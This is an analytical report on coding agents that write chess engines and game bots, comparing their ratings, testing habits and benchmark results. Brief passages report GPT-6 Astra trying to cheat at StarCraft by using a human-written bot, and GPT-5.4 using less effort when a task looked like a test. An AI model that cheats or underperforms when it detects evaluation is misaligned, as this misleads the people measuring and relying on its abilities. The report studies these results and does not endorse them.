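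The closest chess equivalent of the tiebreak is the draw by threefold repetition, which applies when the same position occurs three times with the same player to move. *A RandomGame() benchmark* (sje) reports that 2.5% of ten million random games ended this way, almost exactly the value of r in the experiment. At that rate, a test of 40 random games would contain no such draw 36% of the time. In the engine league, the share was 10.4%, and it might have been higher if the organisers' own draw rule had not ended another 41.3% of games.

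Repetition is more common in competent play partly because players seek it. A player in a worse position may repeat moves to avoid losing, as Qi (2026) explains in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess and its implications*. An engine without the repetition rule could let a losing opponent escape with a draw, or fail to save a lost game of its own. The experiment's performance loss of 0.091 does not apply here, so the formula gives only the chance of missing the fault. Language models also learn the repetition rule in training, so they are more likely to leave it out by mistake or program it wrongly than never to have learned it.

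Perft is a stricter test of move generation than random games because it counts every sequence of moves. Of the 4,865,609 five-ply sequences from the starting position, only 258 end with an en passant capture, according to Jacob's *Perft Stats*. A generator without en passant would count 4,865,351, and the programmer would see the error at once. Random play would seldom produce one of those 258 sequences.

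Testing promotions from the starting position would take almost three days at ten million sequences a second, because the count has to reach the ninth ply, where the Chess Programming Wiki gives a total of 2.4 trillion. A test position called Kiwipete has castling moves at the first ply, an en passant capture at the second and promotions at the fourth. Its four-ply count is 4.1 million, so the same program would finish in under half a second.

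The choice of test positions matters even for experienced programmers. One position on the wiki exposed faults at depth three in engines several years old. In the forum thread *Get MoveGen errorfree*, a programmer describes forgetting that an en passant capture can expose a king to check. The capture removes two pawns from the same row, which can open a line between the king and an enemy rook.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a chess move generator and checked it on 42 random positions without finding an error. But in a game position where White was in check, the generator listed seven moves when only six were legal, because it allowed White to castle out of check. After further training, the model wrote a version that handled this correctly and passed all the task's tests.

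A perft count cannot reveal a mistake in a program's repetition rule. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft* page says the count ignores draws by repetition, the fifty-move rule and insufficient material. The count tests whether the program generates, makes and takes back moves correctly, but not whether it scores a finished game correctly.

Software can record every position in a game correctly and still score the result wrongly, so the mistake can go unnoticed. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) reports an example from a test of language models on xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In xiangqi, a player who forces a repetition by giving check on every move can lose, but the test's software looked for check on the wrong side and therefore scored every threefold repetition as a draw. When the researchers replayed the 138 games that ended in repetition, every recorded position was correct,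 but some of the results changed.

Acher and Jézéquel treat a correct perft count as strong evidence about move generation, then test engines in matches. Matches reach the positions that competent players seek, but they may not reveal why an engine does badly. An engine that ignores repetition still makes only legal moves, so the match software records a draw and reports no error. To find the fault, the programmer or the coding agent (which may already overrate its engine) has to look at the drawn games and notice that the engine was winning when it repeated the position.

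## Coding agents that built whole chess engines

In the Google DeepMind experiments, researchers supplied the tree search and Gemini wrote the rules, while Acher and Jézéquel left the entire engine to coding agents. Between February and April 2026, Acher had Claude Code and Codex build 34 chess engines. The agents wrote 29 of them from scratch, in 17 programming languages, and the other five came from side experiments such as translating a finished engine. The best engine is rated about 2100, which Acher and Jézéquel compare to a solid club player or a weak expert. Most of the others are several hundred points weaker. The agents tested their own engines and usually rated them far too highly.

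### From a short prompt to a working engine

Most sessions began with a short request. Its general form, according to a project summary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, was "I want to build a chess engine in X programming language". The request also asked for a final test of the engine, with an Elo rating from games against engines of similar strength.

After that, Acher could install missing tools, paste in error messages, call for a test or ask for a stronger engine, but could not name any algorithm, data structure or chess technique. The researchers later found no exceptions in 374 follow-up prompts from 24 of the engines, so the agents supplied the knowledge of chess programming. Acher ended a session when the engine played legal games and the agent's attempts to improve it had stalled.

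All the engines in common general-purpose languages use alpha-beta search and deepen it one ply at a time. They also have quiescence search, a transposition table or both. A transposition table stores results for positions already searched, so the engine can reuse them when a different order of moves reaches the same position. Other design choices vary even within one language. In C, for example, Claude Code used bitboards and Codex used an eight-by-eight array. In a Ruby session, Acher and Jézéquel detected 32 features, 23 of which Claude Code added in a single burst. It added most of the rest after requests to improve the rating.

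Some of the languages are badly suited to chess. Brainfuck has eight commands and one pointer that moves along a row of memory cells, so a program can't look up the piece on a given square directly. Claude Code wrote a Python program that generates the Brainfuck code. Each square lookup takes about 20 kilobytes of that code because it has to handle all 64 squares. The finished engine is 5.6 megabytes and searches three plies ahead.

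TeXCCChess is a chess engine written in TeX, a typesetting language. TeX has no built-in arrays, and its routines cannot return a value in the usual way, so the engine stores each result in a global variable. The code and its tables fill about 40,000 lines. The engine searches two plies ahead and takes more than 30 seconds a move. Acher and Jézéquel searched for earlier engines of comparable scope in TeX and Brainfuck and found none, so the agents can write a working engine without a similar program to imitate.

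### Putting the engines on one scale

The agents had estimated their engines' ratings under different time limits and against different opponents. To compare the engines, Acher and Jézéquel rated them again at a single time control of two minutes per side plus one second per move.

Acher and Jézéquel chose five outside opponents. Two were the engines Rustic and Asymptote, which have published ratings of 1820 and 2150 from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a project that tests engines. The other three were Stockfish at skill levels 5, 10 and 15. These levels have no fixed rating, so they first played each level against Rustic and Asymptote on the same computer and estimated ratings of 1658, 2004 and 2325, each with a margin of error of more than 100 points. The agents' engines then played up to 30 games against each opponent. Matches ended early once the result was clear.

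An engine that loses every game gets only an upper limit from this method. Acher and Jézéquel therefore also played the agents' engines against each other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which applies the Elo formula to all the games at once. It looks for the ratings that maximise

sum over all pairs of (points i took from j) × log(expected score of i against j)

while the ratings of the outside opponents stay fixed. Suppose engine B scores 36% against Rustic, which puts it 100 points lower, at 1720. Engine A loses every game to Rustic but scores 24% against B. That puts A 200 points below B, at about 1520, even though A never took a point from an opponent with a known rating. The final model used 3,256 games between 531 pairs of players.

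For engines that scored against the outside opponents, the games among the agents' engines gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of ratings over 12 engines. The two methods conflict for some of the engines that did not score. Claude Code's Ruby engine lost every game to the outside opponents, which put its rating at 1349 or below, but the pooled model put it at 1753 ± 55. An engine of that strength should take about 40% of the points from Rustic and 63% from Stockfish at level 5, so it should hardly ever lose all of those games. Both Python engines have the same problem. Acher and Jézéquel do not explain the conflict, and the true uncertainty for these three engines must be much larger than the stated margin.

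### Ratings from 523 to 2096

The table shows 12 of the 27 engines that received a rating. "Outside opponents" ratings come only from games against the five opponents, and "pooled" ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model. The costs use the same prices for both companies' models ($1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens), so they are useful for comparison but are not what Acher paid.

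| Language | Agent | Agent's own estimate | External rating | Source of rating | Prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Claude Code | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 | Outside opponents | 3 | $2 |
| Rust (repeat attempt) | Claude Code | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 | Outside opponents | 55 | $103 |
| Ruby | Claude Code | 1840 | 1753 ± 55 | Pooled | 46 | $48 |
| C++ | Codex | 2087 | 1709 ± 111 | Outside opponents | 16 | $114 |
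| Python | Codex | 1800 | 1616 ± 55 | Pooled | 10 | $40 |
| Java | Codex | 1806 | 1509 ± 131 | Outside opponents | 7 | $31 |
| C | Claude Code | 1997 | 1440 ± 193 | Outside opponents | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| x86-64 assembly | Codex | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 | Outside opponents | 12 | $66 |
| C | Codex | 1670–1972 | 1402 ± 73 | Pooled | 4 | $22 |
| COBOL | Codex | 1600–1700 | 1365 ± 80 | Pooled | 24 | $474 |
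| APL | Codex | 1040 | 686 ± 205 | Pooled | 26 | $156 |
| SQL | Claude Code | 900–1020 | 523 ± 297 | Pooled | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Four of the 27 engines are rated above 1800, and all four are written in Java or Rust. Sixteen are rated between 1300 and 1753, five are between 1168 and 1299, and the APL and SQL engines are far below the rest. An audit of the 29 engines found two cases of borrowed code. In one of them, Codex had taken the rules of chess from an existing library, so Acher repeated the Rust experiment.

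The other seven engines have no external rating, mostly for practical reasons. Three are written in CSS, the language that styles web pages. They run in a browser and cannot connect to the match software. A Mojo engine stalled at around 900 in its own tests, and a LaTeX engine was weak and lost every game. TeXCCChess and Claude Code's Brainfuck engine were too slow for the time control. The pooled model rates TeXCCChess at −3480, but this only reflects that it lost all 30 of its games, because the model sets no lower limit on the rating of a player that scores no points. The agent that built TeXCCChess estimated its rating at about 1300, and games lost on time can neither confirm nor refute that.

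### Speed and the programming language

The fastest C engine searches about 4.2 million positions a second, compared with 42,000 for Python and 20,000 for Ruby. With ideal move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about six, so an engine 100 times faster can search roughly two and a half plies further in the same time. Carlini's Stockfish port gained about 125 rating points for each tripling of thinking time between one and ten seconds. At that rate, being 100 times slower would lower the rating by about 520 points.

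The ports of the best Java engine are a more direct test. Acher had Codex translate that engine into Rust and COBOL, keeping the same design. In the pooled model, the Java original is rated 2094, the Rust port 1989 and the COBOL port 1404 ± 69. The Rust port is about 100 points below the original, and the COBOL port almost 700 below. Against the outside opponents, the Rust port was rated 1922 ± 106.

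This is good evidence that the language matters, because the design stayed the same. But it doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because Codex may also be worse at translating into COBOL than into Rust, and it attempted each port only once.

Across the engines written from scratch, the pattern is less clear. C and C++ are as fast as Rust, but the four engines written in them have ratings between 1402 and 1709. In the pooled model, Codex's Python engine is about 200 points stronger than either C engine, although the conflict described above makes that lead doubtful. The two Java engines are almost 600 points apart. Acher and Jézéquel conclude that the language sets a loose upper limit on strength, and that an engine's features and how carefully the agent tested it determine how close it gets to that limit. Engines with more search features tended to have higher ratings, but the agents also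 spent more effort on those engines, so the features may not be the cause.

Each language had only one to three sessions, so luck could account for many of the differences. The same agent might produce a noticeably better or worse engine if Acher repeated the request. The gap between the leading engines and those in APL and SQL is too large for luck to explain.

### Prompts and cost

Engines written from scratch took a median of 14 prompts. Those in common general-purpose languages took a median of seven prompts and cost a median of about $40, while the COBOL and Brainfuck engines took 24 to 51 prompts and cost $58 to $474. The 27 engines with cost records cost about $3,100 in total.

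The best engine was among the cheapest. It took three prompts and cost about $2, or $7.74 at Anthropic's list prices. Codex's COBOL engine used more than 200 times as many tokens and is over 700 points weaker. Engines in unusual languages were not always expensive, though. TeXCCChess cost about $8, and an engine in Rocq, a language for writing proofs, cost $1.49.

Acher and Jézéquel attribute most of the cost to repeated rounds of testing and repair. In the Ruby session with Claude Code, about 44% of the prompts were requests for fixes, mainly to errors in move generation that the agent's own perft tests had exposed. In one of the COBOL sessions, 39% of the prompts dealt with crashes and illegal moves during matches. Other engines compiled and played correctly at the first attempt and needed almost no repairs. An agent that makes a subtle mistake early can therefore cost far more than one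 that happens to avoid it.

### How the agents tested their engines

The agents tested their work early and often. Of the 34 engines, 26 came with a perft test and 30 with software for matches against Stockfish. The typical agent ran its first match while working on the first prompt and had run its first perft test by the second. Acher and Jézéquel stress that the agents set up these tests on their own initiative. This is fair for the perft tests, but the opening request asked for a rating from games against other engines, so the agents were partly following instructions when they arranged matches.

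The agents could check their perft counts against published figures, but their strength tests were much less reliable. Of the 23 engines with both an agent's estimate and an external rating, the agents overrated 20 and underrated three. They overrated 15 by more than 200 points.

The assembly engine had the largest discrepancy. Codex rated it at 2481, but games against outside opponents put it at 1403, which is 1,078 points lower. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2481 would be expected to score 99.8% against one rated 1403.

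One weakness was the small number of games, typically 10 to 30 against each opponent, which leaves a margin of error of more than 100 points either way. Small samples alone don't explain why the estimates were usually too high, because chance is as likely to lower a result as to raise it.

The opponents' labels also inflated the engines' ratings. Most agents used the Stockfish setting that limits its strength to a chosen rating. On Acher's computer, Stockfish played at about 2050 when set to 2400, and at about 2150 when set to 2600. An engine that scored 50% against the "2400" opponent would therefore get a rating about 350 points too high. The labels also exaggerate progress at this level, because a real gain of 100 points looks like 200. Acher and Jézéquel instead used skill levels they had calibrated themselves.

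Time limits also affected the results. Most of the agents' matches allowed only 0.05 to 0.2 seconds a move. Acher and Jézéquel argue that this favours engines with a shallow search, since neither side has time to look far ahead. In one comparison, the same engine rated about 300 points higher at 0.2 seconds a move against Stockfish set to 2400 than at the study's slower time control against Stockfish at skill level 10. Both the opponent and the time limit differed, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

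To see whether the agents had reported lucky results, Acher and Jézéquel repeated the original tests for 11 engines, playing 953 games in all. For nine of the 11, the new rating was within 150 points of the agent's claim. Eight of the 11 also have an external rating for comparison. The agents had tested seven of these with the strength-limiting setting, and the repeated tests rated them an average of 348 points above their external ratings. Claude Code had tested the eighth, a C++ engine, against Stockfish's skill levels, and the repeated test put it 195 points below its external rating. The agents had reported their measurements honestly, and repeating the same test would not have revealed the error.

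Playing more games didn't solve the problem either. In the repeat attempt at Rust, Claude Code played 1,200 games against four levels of Stockfish and estimated a rating of 1853 ± 25, while the external rating was 1989 ± 105. Acher also had to step in because the agent kept playing opponents that were plainly too weak or too strong. The engine scored 7.5% in its 300 games against the strongest level, and by the standard-error formula those games gave about as much information as 83 games against an equal opponent.

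### What an inflated rating does to the engine

An agent that relies on a misleading test can keep useless changes, throw away good ones and stop too soon. Codex finished its first C engine after four prompts and reported a rating between 1670 and 1972. The engine's external rating is about 1400. Acher accepted it in the belief that it was several hundred points stronger.

Acher and Jézéquel then tried to improve the other C engine, which Claude Code had rated at 1997. They restarted from its final version with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed 30 more prompts. This time the agent tested its changes in 14-game matches against Rustic and against Stockfish at skill level 10, both with known ratings. Its two changes were to correct how the transposition table marks stored scores as exact values, upper limits or lower limits, and to double the table's size. The engine's pooled rating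 rose from 1415 ± 65 to 1798 ± 82, at a cost of about $30.

Acher and Jézéquel present this as evidence that a better test leads to a better engine. The engine did improve, but the cause is uncertain. At the end of the session the agent believed that the engine's strength was "hovering around baseline", because 14 games are too few to detect even an improvement of this size. The agent therefore can't have learned from games against the better-calibrated opponents that its changes were working. The extra prompts alone may have been enough for it to find the faulty table, and nobody checked this by giving it the same number of prompts with its old test. The experiment does show that an engine can still have an error that weakens it by hundreds of points after its agent has stopped looking for one.

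### Sable and the effect of human direction

Acher and Jézéquel's engines are far weaker than the best human-written ones, but the researchers point out that they did not aim for top strength. Their prompts asked for improvement without naming a target, and the sessions ended when progress slowed. A more demanding user can get a much stronger engine from a model.

*Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) announced a C++ engine that Anthropic's Claude had written over about a week. Hogarth put its rating at about 3200, some 1,100 points above the best engine in the study. Claude worked through a chat interface and could compile and test code before handing it over. Hogarth ran the longer tests and reported the results to Claude.

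When a user on the forum where the engine appeared asked who had made the technical decisions, Hogarth answered that most of them, including the search techniques and board representation, came from Claude. Hogarth set goals such as making the engine faster or reaching a rating of 3000, decided which ideas to pursue, and judged whether apparent gains were real.

One of those goals was a neural network for the evaluation function, trained on games the engine played against itself. Hogarth repeated the process four times on a home computer with a graphics card, each time using the latest network to score the positions the next one would learn from. Acher's rules would have forbidden suggesting a neural network, because that names a technique.

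Hogarth estimated the rating from matches with four opponents on CCRL's blitz list.

| Opponent | Games | Sable's score | Opponent's CCRL rating | Rating implied for Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inanis 1.6.0 | 100 | 70% | 3000 | 3150 |
| Stash v27 | 180 | 76% | 3057 | 3260 |
| Stash v30 | 180 | 54% | 3166 | 3195 |
| Stash v32 | 180 | 43% | 3252 | 3200 |

This is a better test than most of the agents ran. The opponents have published ratings, the last two are close to Sable in strength, and the matches against those two are long enough to narrow the confidence interval to around 50 points either way. The matches allowed two minutes a game plus one second a move, the same time control that Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives for CCRL's blitz list. The main weakness is that three of the four opponents are versions of Stash, so the estimate would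 be off if Sable did unusually well or badly against that engine.

Hogarth described 3200 as a personal estimate, not an official listing, and asked for independent tests. A forum user called chessica ran one, in which Sable scored 29.9% in 72 games against nine other programs. This gave a rating of 3356, but chessica had set the scale by searching Google for Stockfish's rating and taking the middle of the range it returned. Chessica later suggested subtracting 150 points to match CCRL, which gives 3206.

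The test supports Hogarth's figure, but less strongly than the agreement suggests. The correction depends on the rating of Stockfish, which finished more than 450 points above Sable, and 72 games leave a margin of error of about 65 points in each direction. Still, the test makes a gross overestimate, like those in Acher and Jézéquel's study, unlikely. Hogarth has since renamed the engine Onyx and reports that version 2.0 is about 190 points stronger.

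It is hard to say how much of Sable's lead comes from human direction. Sable had a neural network, days of work and a person who checked the results carefully, and Hogarth did not say which version of Claude wrote it. Models also differ in how well they test without being told to. Colin Jenkins, another chess programmer in Hogarth's thread, asks one model after another to improve the current best engine in a collection and tells each that some testing tools may be useful. Grok 4.3 did not use the tools, while Claude Opus 4.8 used them to run a statistical test and a series of matches.

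### Comparing the engines with unaided play

The best model in the ChessBench report has an unaided rating of 1149. On the Lichess Classical list, GPT-5.4 is rated 1148 at high effort and Claude Opus 4.5 is rated 1010. The Java engine's rating of 2096 is about 950 to 1,100 points higher, which suggests that a model from early 2026 could write an engine that plays much better than the model does.

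The size of that advantage is uncertain because the ratings come from different pools. Acher and Jézéquel tied theirs to engine ratings from CCRL, while the Lichess Classical list is tied to a website for human players. Even among tests of unaided play, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings differ by about 1,000 points. Games between an engine and the model that wrote it would have avoided this problem, but the study included none.

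The models don't match exactly either. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, not Opus 4.5. Codex mostly ran GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.4 worked only on the APL engine, whose rating of 686 is below the model's unaided rating. An engine written in an unsuitable language may well play worse than the model that wrote it would play unaided.

Newer models also play better unaided. On the Lichess Classical list, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 2243 and GPT-6 Astra 1996. Both ratings are close to the Java engine's, so it is no longer clear that the engines in this study would beat the best language models. Sable very probably would, since it is rated almost 1,000 points above Gemini 4 Carbon, which is a large gap even though the ratings come from different pools. The newer models can presumably write stronger engines too, but they were released after the study ended.

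The two kinds of rating also reflect very different amounts of work, since the agents could keep revising their engines while a person asked for improvements. The median session lasted 2.3 hours and took ten prompts, and the repeat attempt at Rust spanned about 70 hours. The programming took place before the rated games began, so it used none of the engine's clock time.

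## Solvers written against the clock

The coding agents that built chess engines for Acher and Jézéquel had no deadline, and when an agent stopped, a person could ask it for more improvements. A model that decides to write a solver in the middle of a task would have less time and no such help. Some tests come closer to this by giving a coding agent a fixed period to write a program, which then plays without the model. Such tests exist for Connect Four and StarCraft, but apparently none has been published for chess. In three hours, one model usually produced a Connect Four program that beat a perfect opponent. In one hour, no model produced a StarCraft bot that could compete with the best human-written ones.

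### Three hours to build a Connect Four player

In April 2026, Sherwood and colleagues published a test in which coding agents had three hours to build an AlphaZero-style Connect Four player. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 and applied to chess, shogi and Go, starts with only the rules and improves by playing against itself, using a neural network and a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.

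The search uses the network's estimates instead of random playouts. In each position, the next simulation tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run nine simulations, eight of move A and one of move B. If A has an average result of 0.10 and a probability of 0.6, its value is 0.10 + 0.6 × 3/9, or 0.30. If B has an average result of 0 and a probability of 0.3, its value is 0.3 × 3/2, or 0.45. The search tries B next, even though A has done better so far, because it has hardly examined B.

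After a batch of games, training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of simulations that the search gave each move, and its estimates towards the games' results. The better network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. An agent that builds such a player must write the rules, the search, the network and the training program, and still leave enough of the three hours for training.

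The programs played Connect Four against a solver that never makes a mistake. James Allen and Victor Allis independently showed in 1988 that the first player can force a win by starting in the centre column, so a program that moves second always loses to the solver. A program that moves first can win, but only if it never gives up the forced win, because the solver will not make a mistake that restores it. The first player makes at most 21 moves in a game. If a program makes all 21 and each has an independent 95% chance of preserving the win, it wins 34% of the time. At 99%, it wins 81% of the time.

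Claude Opus 4.7's programs beat the solver when moving first in seven of eight trials, and no other agent did so in more than two. If the next best agent also had eight trials and the two were equally capable, a lead at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. A win shows only that the program handled the positions that arose in that game, so a winning program might still make mistakes in other positions.

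The agents could build on a published method. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists several public versions of AlphaZero, including AlphaZero General, which began as a course project and already supports Connect Four. The agents' task was still harder than the one in Lehrach and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers supplied the tree search.

Sherwood and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 used more of its time when the task looked less like a test. A score from a timed test may therefore depend partly on how much of the time the model uses. If a model stops early only because the task looks like a test, its score will understate what it could build for an ordinary user.

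### One hour to write a StarCraft bot

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives a model one hour to write a bot that plays *StarCraft: Brood War*, a game in which players gather resources, put up buildings and command armies in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. McPheeters published the first results in September and a revised version, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), in October. The models write the bots in C++, and every bot plays the Protoss, one of the game's three species, on three maps. A game ends when one side has lost all its buildings or after 60 minutes of game time.

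In the October version, the model starts with a bot that only mines. It also gets the source code of three demonstration bots and two standard libraries, one for simulating combat and one for analysing maps. It can compile its bot, play practice games and read reports on them. It cannot submit the bot early. The harness collects whatever is in the folder when the hour ends, so a model that breaks its code in the last few minutes may have nothing that runs.

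| | September version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Models, with five attempts each | 10 | 9 |
| Harness | The same for every model | Each company's own coding agent |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest available |
| Opponents | 12 existing bots and the other models' bots | 13 existing bots |
| Games per pair of bots | 6 | 18 |
| Score | 0 for the weakest demonstration bot, 100 for the strongest human-written bot | Percentage of games won |

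In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first, and GPT-6 Sol was also clearly ahead of the other seven models. In October, GPT-6 Astra clearly led. GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of the cost, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which scored between 37 and 39. McPheeters changed the harness, the reasoning effort and the scoring at the same time, so it is unclear why Claude Opus 5.5 fell behind.

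A score of 38 is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the 13 opponents are demonstration bots whose code the models could read. A bot that won every game against those three would already score 23, and would need to win only about 19% of its games against the ten competitive human-written bots to reach 38.

GPT-6 Astra's five bots won 7% of their 270 games, or about 19, against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The other models won fewer. By the Elo formula, Astra's win rate corresponds to a disadvantage of roughly 450 points. McPheeters notes that tournaments for human-written bots are played under much harder conditions than these three maps, so the real gap may be larger.

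The one-hour limit explains part of the gap. McPheeters says the best models now benefit significantly from working for more than an hour, and he plans longer versions of the test. Until those results exist, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the deadline and how much from the models' inability to write a better bot. The agents also had no internet access in October, so they could not download a finished bot. That precaution matters because GPT-6 Astra had already tried to use a human-written bot to get ahead at StarCraft, as Lane (2026) reports in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*.

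### Practice against strong opponents

The best predictor of a model's score in October was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely or never played them, and finished at or near the bottom.

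This fits what happened with the chess engines, where agents often tested against badly chosen opponents and so learned little about how to improve. An agent can see what went wrong from the record of a loss to Stardust, but it learns little from another win over a demonstration bot that its own bot already beats every time.

But the evidence is a correlation across nine models. A model that programs better might both practise more sensibly and write better code, without the practice causing the higher score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots, so a model can get a middling score without strong practice opponents. McPheeters could test whether practice affects the score by randomly assigning different practice opponents to the same model.

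The 13 practice opponents were also the opponents in the final test. A model could therefore raise its score by finding a weakness in one of them, even if its own bot became no better against other opponents. Games against human-written bots that the model had not played before would show how much of the benefit carries over.

Results also varied between attempts. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with nine points for GPT-6 Astra and eight for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who asks for a single bot could easily get a better one from the lower-ranked of two similar models.

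StarSkirmish scores correlated only weakly (0.26) with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability that combines results from many tests. GPT-6 Astra tied for fourth of the nine models on that index. The scores followed results on olympiad programming problems in C++ more closely. McPheeters suggests that companies may tune their models for the best-known tests, which would make those tests less informative about other work.

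### The same game without writing a bot

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had coding agents play 171 StarCraft matches by sending commands during the game. Codex running the Astra model at its extra-high reasoning setting won all 18 of its games against the other agents. Swerdlow still judged that no model got beyond a beginner's level and that a beginner using a simple early attack would have won every game.

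Time was a large part of the problem. In its 18 games, Codex with Astra averaged 12.6 actions a minute, or about one every five seconds. A StarCraft bot can act on every frame, 24 times a second. Older models tended to treat the game as turn-based and lost their armies while they were still reasoning. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 at its extra-high setting produced more than 11,000 tokens of reasoning but sent only six batches of commands and never built a combat unit.

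The live players and the bots faced different opponents, so the two tests don't measure the difference between them, but it is probably large. GPT-6 Astra's bots beat some of the strongest human-written bots at least occasionally, which a player at beginner level could hardly do. A chess position stays the same while a model thinks about its move, but a StarCraft game continues. Writing a bot lets the model do its thinking before the game, when the delay doesn't affect play.

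### Improvement over repeated rounds

Other tests limit how many times a model can revise its program. LLM Skirmish (2026) uses a strategy game based on Screeps, which people play by writing JavaScript. Each of five models writes a script, then revises it four times using the results of its matches. The organisers ran five tournaments, then had all 125 scripts play one another in 7,750 simulated matches. Every script played the same opponents, so a higher win rate in a later round reflects a better script.

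Four of the five models wrote better scripts in the last round than in the first. The average win rate rose by 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, 16% for GLM 4.7, 7% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro, had the best scripts in the first round, with a win rate of 70%, and the worst in later rounds, with an average of 15%. Its first scripts were short and attacked immediately. In later rounds it read far more of the previous results into its context than the other models did, and LLM Skirmish suggests that the excess text made its work worse. The harness may also have suited it badly. Someone choosing a program after one round would have picked Gemini's, but after five rounds would have picked Claude's. Longer code did not always do better, and one GPT-5.2 script with 39 helper functions ranked in the bottom tenth.

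*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger test, with eight models, six games and 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds. A model had up to 30 steps per round to edit its program. Its only memory between rounds was what it had saved in its own files, and the records of the latest matches were added to those files.

Models that fell behind rarely caught up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. For o3, the figures were 65% and 26%. After five losses in a row, no model won the next round more than 15% of the time. Some of this pattern would appear even if neither side changed its program, because the side with the weaker one would keep losing. The results show that revisions rarely overturned an opponent's lead, even over 15 rounds, but they don't show that losing made the models program worse.

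Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each edit a model made followed from evidence and whether the model had tested it, and compared a sample of these judgements with those of human readers. For every model outside the Claude Sonnet family, more than 65% of rounds included edits that neither the match records nor tests supported. Although the prompt explicitly suggested testing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in only 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 20%. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for its losses in 46% of rounds, often after reading only the first lines of a match record, which did not reach the decisive moment.

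Letting models read the opponent's previous program did not reliably improve their results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds and did slightly worse than before, while GPT-5 opened it in 12.8% and did better.

Human-written programs remained well ahead. Yang and colleagues had four models climb a ladder of 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble, a game of fighting robots, and another of 264 for Core War, in which two programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. No model reached the top of either ladder. They call GPT-5 mini's results the best, at 57th in RobotRumble and 260th in Core War, but this appears to be a mistake. If first place is the strongest, those are the worst results of the four models, and the best are Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43rd in RobotRumble and GPT-5's 201st in Core War. This reading also fits the models' results against one another and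 the paper's conclusion that a substantial gap remains.

### Chess programs that got worse

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a timed chess test, though it limits the number of rounds instead of the hours. Agents wrote programs for chess, Gomoku, bridge and Texas hold'em. After each of the first three rounds, every agent received the match records, the ranking and the other agents' code, then wrote a new version. The researchers played all the versions against each other and fitted a straight line to each agent's scores over the four rounds. The slope measures how much the agent's programs improved or deteriorated.

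Chess was the only one of these games in which the programs got worse on average. Of 11 entries, eight declined, two improved, and one never won a game. Among the agents with a minimal harness, Claude 4 wrote the best first-round program. It won 90% of its games in that round, then its score fell by about 0.06 per round. The steepest decline was 0.21 per round, or 0.64 over three revisions.

Fu and colleagues think chess was too complex for the agents to learn useful lessons from the feedback, but a simpler cause, programs that stopped running, may account for much of the decline. A program that no longer ran counted as a failed round, and a drop of 0.64 looks more like the result of a broken program than of gradually worse play. There was a similarly large drop in Gomoku, where GPT's score fell from 0.50 to 0.02 after one revision. Most agents would have done better by submitting their first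 working version instead of their last version.

Each agent went through the full series only once, and the models date from 2025. The later agents in Acher and Jézéquel's study improved many of their engines over a session, and they could use perft counts to catch broken move generation. This suggests that chess is not too complex for this kind of revision if an agent checks each change before keeping it.

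### What the successes had in common

Connect Four suited a programmer in a hurry in several ways. First, its rules fit in a few lines of code and determine exactly what each move does, so a program can search ahead without error. A StarCraft bot sees only part of the map and has to estimate how a battle will go, which is why the model received a combat simulator. Exact rules are not enough, however, since the models still lost to human-written programs in Core War, whose rules are also exact.

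Sherwood and colleagues' agents also knew which algorithm to use. AlphaZero's method specifies what to build and how the program should improve, while no comparable method exists for StarCraft or Core War. Without a method in the instructions, a model may make poor use of search even where search would work. In *ProxyWar*, Peng, Wang and Wu (2026) had 18 older models write Python players for nine games, including Connect Four, with up to three rounds of repairs. A program could take 45 seconds over each decision, but none averaged more than about 0.3 seconds across the games. Some of the games need little computation, and a well-designed program may decide quickly, but using less than 1% of the allowed time suggests that most of the players looked ahead little or not at all.

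Practice games also take little computation in Connect Four. A game lasts at most 42 moves, so an AlphaZero-style player that runs 100 simulations per move needs at most 4,200 network evaluations per game. At 10,000 evaluations a second, it can play about 17,000 games against itself in two hours. A StarCraft game can last 86,400 frames, with dozens of units to direct. A model that has one hour for both programming and practice can play far fewer of these games, so each one matters more. This may be why the choice of practice opponent was so closely tied to the score.

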